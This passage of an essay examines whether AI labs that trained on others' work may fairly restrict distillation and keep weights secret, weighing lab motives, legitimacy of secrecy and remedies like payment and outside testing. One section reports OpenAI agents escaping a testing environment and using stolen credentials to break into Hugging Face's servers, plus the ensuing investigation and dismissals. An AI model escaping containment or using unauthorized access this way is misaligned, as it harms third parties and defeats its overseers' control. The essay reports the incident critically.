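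Patrick Todd, one of the critics, points out in *A Unified Account of the Moral Standing to Blame* (2019) that people can be hypocrites in private, or while raging at a villain in *Game of Thrones*, when nobody is treated unequally. He thinks people lose the standing to blame when they are not committed to the value they invoke. He imagines Simon, a shop owner who shoplifts from other shops and is furious when somebody shoplifts from his. Samuel, another owner, has never shoplifted, but only because he has no car and there is nothing worth robbing within walking distance. Todd thinks Samuel has no more right to be outraged than Simon.

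A lab that avoided pirate libraries only because its lawyers feared a lawsuit would resemble Samuel. On Todd's account, a lab with a bad record can also complain if it now respects other people's work. Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement is weak evidence of such a change, since Anthropic agreed to it after a judge sent the piracy claim to trial. Paying authors when no court was likely to require it would be better evidence.

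Some philosophers doubt that hypocrites lose anything, and *Hypocrisy and Epistemic Injustice* (Carey 2024) names Macalester Bell and Daniela Dover among them. Todd also quotes an anonymous referee who thought the hypocrite's blame of others was fine and his only fault was not blaming himself. Todd replies that a colleague who never answers emails on time and never feels bad about it is annoying, but is more annoying when he scolds someone else for a late reply, so the scolding must be a further fault. This disagreement matters little to a newspaper with a grievance against Anthropic, because Wallace, Todd and the referee would all want Anthropic to judge its crawler by the standard it applies to MiniMax.

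Challenges to standing are also easy to turn against the people who make them. A later article, also called *Casting the first stone*, argues that Cohen had no standing to condemn Israel's condemnation. Newspapers are vulnerable too, since Masnick thinks the *New York Times* could face liability for ordinary reporting under the theories it uses against OpenAI.

Standing is the right to blame others, and a lab can do much of what it wants without blaming anyone. It can warn that a model is dangerous, keep the weights on its own servers and close an account opened under a false name. A lab that has lost its standing should criticize distillers less on moral grounds, but it has no duty to give them the weights.

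### Whether the lab is believable

Hypocrisy can also make a lab lose influence over what other people think. Isserow and Klein (2017) argue in *Hypocrisy and Moral Authority* that hypocrites undermine their claim to moral authority, a status that depends on the rest of the community. Carey adds that influential hypocrites can mislead others about how much morality demands by pretending to meet a standard they don't keep. If the largest labs present training on others' outputs as plainly wrong, a student with a small research project may feel bound by a rule the labs have never applied to themselves.

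Conduct is also evidence of motive. Suppose a reader thinks it equally likely that a lab keeps its weights secret mainly for safety or mainly for profit. The reader then learns that the lab bans training a rival on any of its answers, including ones about spelling. Suppose a profit-seeking lab would adopt such a ban 60% of the time and a safety-minded one 30% of the time. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives

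P(safety | ban) = (0.5 × 0.3) ÷ (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.15 ÷ 0.45 = 1/3

Only the ratio matters, so 20% and 10% would give the same answer. The numbers are invented, and it is hard to say whether any real conduct is twice as likely from a profit-seeking lab.

Training on the web is weak evidence about whether a lab keeps its weights secret for safety or for commercial reasons. A lab that wanted a strong model for safety research would train on the web too, because nobody knows another way to build one. The likelihood ratio is therefore close to one, and a reader who starts at 0.5 should stay near it. A broad ban on training with a model's outputs is stronger evidence of a commercial motive, since safety gives a reason to restrict only dangerous outputs. Even so, a safety-minded lab needs revenue to stay in business, and its lawyers might write the same ban. Most labs probably have both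 motives, but the example treats them as alternatives for simplicity.

Other conduct suggests a concern for safety. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to trusted defenders. A company that cared only about sales would have been tempted to sell it to everyone. If a safety-minded lab was twice as likely as a sales-driven one to hold the model back, the reader's estimate that the lab is safety-minded returns from one third to one half.

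That ratio is also open to doubt. A limited release is good publicity, and it suits a company that lacks the computing power to serve everyone. In the newsletter Interconnects, a critic treats Anthropic's safety-based policy recommendations as part of a wider effort to keep technology from its competitors. The critic does not blame the staff, but thinks people on course to become very rich find it easy to believe in their company's safety culture. Even sincere people can overestimate a danger when they have a financial interest in doing so.

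A lab's motives matter less once an independent tester has examined its model. Suppose a new model has a 20% chance of being dangerous before anyone comments. Every lab would announce a real danger 90% of the time. If the model were harmless, a safety-minded lab would still call it dangerous 10% of the time, and a profit-seeking lab would do so 60% of the time to excuse its secrecy. An independent tester has the same error rates as the safety-minded lab.

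| Who calls the model dangerous | Chance that it is |
|---|---|
| A lab with a 1/2 chance of being safety-minded | 39% |
| A lab with a 1/3 chance of being safety-minded | 34% |
| An independent tester | 69% |

On these numbers, the evidence about motive changes the estimate by 5 points, while replacing the lab with an independent tester changes it by 30 or more. A 34% chance that a model could help someone make a dangerous virus is easily enough reason to withhold its weights. Doubts about a lab's motives therefore justify demanding outside tests, but they are a poor reason to demand publishing the weights.

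### Whether the lab should have the power to decide

At present, the developer usually judges which models are too dangerous to publish. Axios reported in July 2026 that the United States had no detailed safety standards for its own models and that the administration was still working them out.

A lab may reply that, like a novelist with her drafts, it doesn't need permission to keep its own property private. That is a fair reply about an old model that nobody would use. It is weaker when the lab exercises something like public authority, as when it decides which companies may use the best available tool to search the world's software for flaws, or relies on its own judgement to ask governments to restrict other people's models.

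Joseph Raz argued in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that an authority is legitimate over people if they would follow their own reasons better by obeying it than by judging for themselves. A patient, for example, has good reason to follow a pharmacist's instructions about dosage. Raz also thought an authority should base its decisions on the reasons of the people it directs. A lab that tests whether its models could help with weapons knows more about that subject than the public, so it has a good claim to be followed there. But the lab's profits are not among the public's reasons, so its secrecy should cover only what safety requires.

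Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane wrote in 2006 about bodies such as the World Trade Organization, which make rules for people who cannot vote them out. They wanted such a body to avoid serious injustice, to provide benefits that no feasible alternative would provide better, to keep to its own stated aims and procedures, and to give outsiders the information they need to challenge it. They did not require a perfect institution, because the world may need an imperfect one. If labs are also compared with the alternatives, the safety case for secrecy ends when a public model has the same dangerous abilities, because withholding the lab's model then no longer provides the benefit. The information requirement also implies that outsiders should be able to check the lab's claims.

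Dennis Thompson pointed out in *Democratic Secrecy* (1999) that some policies fail if the public knows the details, but that citizens cannot hold anyone to account for policies they know nothing about. He thought secrecy could be acceptable if citizens could openly debate the rules for what stays secret. For example, a town can debate whether its police should drive unmarked cars without publishing the number plates. A lab could likewise publish the test results that would lead it to withhold a model, and omit the recipes behind the tests.

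None of these writers deals directly with who should bear the burden of secrecy, but public health practice is a good guide. A government that kills a farmer's healthy cattle to stop an epidemic usually compensates the farmer, because everyone benefits and the farmer would otherwise bear the loss alone. A lab that withholds a model's weights for everyone's safety while selling access to the model gains from a restriction that burdens researchers and competitors. It should share the gain or reduce the burden.

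The table applies the resulting tests to what closed labs generally restrict.

| Restriction | Covers only what safety needs | Lasts only as long as needed | Outsiders can check | Burdens shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights of the strongest models | Yes | Rarely has an end date | In part | Little |
| Weights of much weaker, older models | Mostly no | No | Little | Little |
| Lists of works used in training | No, apart from dangerous research | No end date | Rarely | No |
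| Safety findings | Only details that help attackers | Varies | In part | Little |
| Ban on training rivals with outputs | Only for dangerous answers | No | Not applicable | No |

The restriction on Mythos Preview does fairly well. It covered a model with a dangerous ability, and when the defenders found vulnerabilities, the software's users benefited whether or not those users were Anthropic's customers. In June the public got Claude Fable 5, a successor with extra safeguards, so most people waited about two months for a model of that class. American government evaluators could test Mythos Preview itself.

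The restriction's biggest weakness is that Anthropic chose which defenders got access. A volunteer who maintains a widely used program had no right to be included or to appeal. The safeguards that later blocked Hugging Face's investigation of a break-in suggest that labs can shut out people who are plainly defenders. A group of intruders also gained unauthorized access to Mythos that spring. Critics who call the restriction pointless because open-weight models were close behind have a stronger case against prolonging it than against imposing it in April.

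### Safety findings and the OpenAI dismissals

If a lab hides its weights for safety, the public depends on the lab's account of what its models do. Secrecy about safety findings therefore undermines the case for secrecy about weights. Labs have good reason to withhold some details for a while, such as those of an unrepaired flaw that an attacker could use, but this rarely justifies hiding what the findings concluded.

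In June 2024, South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections* reported that current and former staff thought broad confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing safety concerns outside their companies. In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face's servers, looking for information they needed for a task. OpenAI brought in METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, which published a detailed report in late August. Members of Congress still complained, in a letter to chief executive Sam Altman published by Rep. Casar's office, that OpenAI had failed to detect the incident for several days and had not released the relevant logs.

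Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety employees, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been METR's technical contact for the investigation, and Balesni had also worked on it. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes the company's statement that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI told *Fortune* it had found a pattern of misconduct by all three. The company did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident, or disclose the specific violations.

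The three give a different account. Korbak says OpenAI told him, in person and not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR, but he says talking to METR was his job. Wang says the company's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. The company had given her that access for recruiting, and she had asked the IT department to remove it, but it failed to do so. In their joint letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, the three add that she opened a sensitive email by accident and told the executive within minutes. Balesni was working with other companies to keep models' reasoning readable by human monitors, and says that board members and senior executives knew about the work. In the letter, the three deny that any of them leaked a story about this subject to *The Information*, a technology news site.

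Outsiders cannot tell who is right, because OpenAI has published no details and the three are defending themselves. A careful lab needs rules on sensitive information and might dismiss people who broke them, but a lab that wanted less scrutiny might also find such rules convenient. The dismissals are therefore only modest evidence about OpenAI's motives.

Their effect on outside checking does not depend on the motive. Korbak and colleagues worry that employees will now be afraid to work closely with outside safety groups. They ask OpenAI to put in writing how staff may do so, and to keep Altman's 12 September promise to give independent evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. OpenAI could answer much of the suspicion without revealing anything sensitive by letting someone independent review the three cases and publish a conclusion. OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, which received the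 letter, could ask for such a review.

### Measures that would narrow the asymmetry

A lab can reduce the asymmetry a good deal while keeping every dangerous model's weights secret.

#### Payment

A lab that paid the people whose work it trained on would share the burdens and help restore its standing. The main objection is that such payments would entrench the richest companies. Masnick agrees with the Justice Department that only giant companies could afford licences if courts ruled that training was not fair use, and he expects the makers of open-weight models to suffer most.

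That objection applies to a legal duty that falls equally on everyone. A voluntary payment by Anthropic would impose no duty on a start-up. Anthropic's lawyers might still resist, because the existence of a market in training licences can count against a developer under the fourth fair use factor, as it did against Ross. Congress could remove that risk by saying in law that voluntary payments are not evidence of such a market.

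#### Honoured opt-outs

Labs could treat any clear refusal as binding, even if it appears only in a website's terms and not in robots.txt. The excuse that a crawler can't read legal prose is weak, because the labs' own models are used to read contracts. If 50 million websites had terms of 3,000 tokens each, reading them all would take 150 billion tokens. At the $10 per million tokens that Claude Fable 5 cost customers in June, that comes to $1.5 million, and a cheaper model would be good enough.

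Websites might refuse by default to let labs train on their content, which would leave the next model with less to learn from. That would be a real loss, but a lab that withholds its own weights by default has weak grounds to object. It could offer to pay the sites that refused.

#### Data disclosure

Payment and opt-outs both require a service where authors can find out whether a lab trained on their work. Without one, authors can't claim a share or check that a lab honored their opt-out. Labs might want a settled payment system before offering one, because each confirmation could lead to a lawsuit.

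#### Supervised outside access

The industry's July letter defending open-weight models, which Willison quotes, warns that closed models can "fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect". Supervised access is the most direct answer to this concern. In one visit to the lab, testers could measure how easily an attacker might retrain the model and how much of particular books it had memorized.

The value of outside testing depends on the terms of access. If a lab can dismiss the testers and edit their report, they can confirm only what the lab lets them see. Testers should be able to publish their conclusions without the lab's consent, and a third party should settle disputes about what to leave out for security. A government body could do that, although authors might not trust a government that had sided with the labs in court.

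#### Delayed release

A lab could commit in advance to publishing a model's weights once public models matched it in every dangerous subject and independent testers had tried and failed to make it dangerous by retraining it. This is safer than setting a fixed date, because a model may turn out to be more harmful than it seemed at launch. Retired models are the obvious place to start.

Delayed publication does little for authors, and the lab would first have to test the model for memorized books, which is another use for supervised access. The main benefit would be to make the lab's safety claims more believable, since publishing a harmless model on schedule would be better evidence than any statement that it withheld the others for safety.

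#### Permitted distillation

Slashdot's *Should US Open-Weight AI Labs 'Distill' Frontier Models Too?* (2026) reports that Garry Tan, who runs the start-up investor Y Combinator, supports distillation of American models by American companies. He wants smaller American labs to train open-weight models on the leading models' answers, buying access "through the front door", without stolen credentials. Asked about Chinese distillation, he said "I would do nothing". He thinks labs overreach when they dictate what customers do with answers, especially since they asked nobody's permission to train on human knowledge. He most fears that a single company will control the best AI.

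Tan accepts that frontier models must keep a price premium so that their makers can stay in business, and calls the balance "a tightrope". Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* lists the open questions: who qualifies for access, how far it should trail the frontier, what it should cost, and which abilities to leave out. Both firms invest in start-ups that would gain from cheaper models. Microsoft and the other signatories of the industry's July letter also have an interest. They call distillation a widely used technique and want targeted rules against unlawful extraction.

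A separate distillation price could protect the premium. Judging by the largest Chinese campaigns, a serious distiller might want 400 billion tokens, which would have cost at most $10 million at the February list price. At five times that price, the lab would receive at most $50 million. A well-funded company could pay that, and the lab could charge academics the ordinary rate, since a university could not.

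Safety concerns limit which answers a lab could sell for training. A lab could exclude hacking and biology and still allow training on translation, spreadsheets and most programming. However, Kimi K3.1 Pro suggests that models good at programming also pick up hacking ability. Selling answers only from models that public models have already matched would reduce that risk. A distiller's promise to add safeguards would give little protection if it published its weights.

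Tan's limit to American companies would be hard to defend as reciprocity, because labs also trained on French novels and Hungarian news sites. A developer in Lyon has as good a claim to learn from Claude as one in Ohio.
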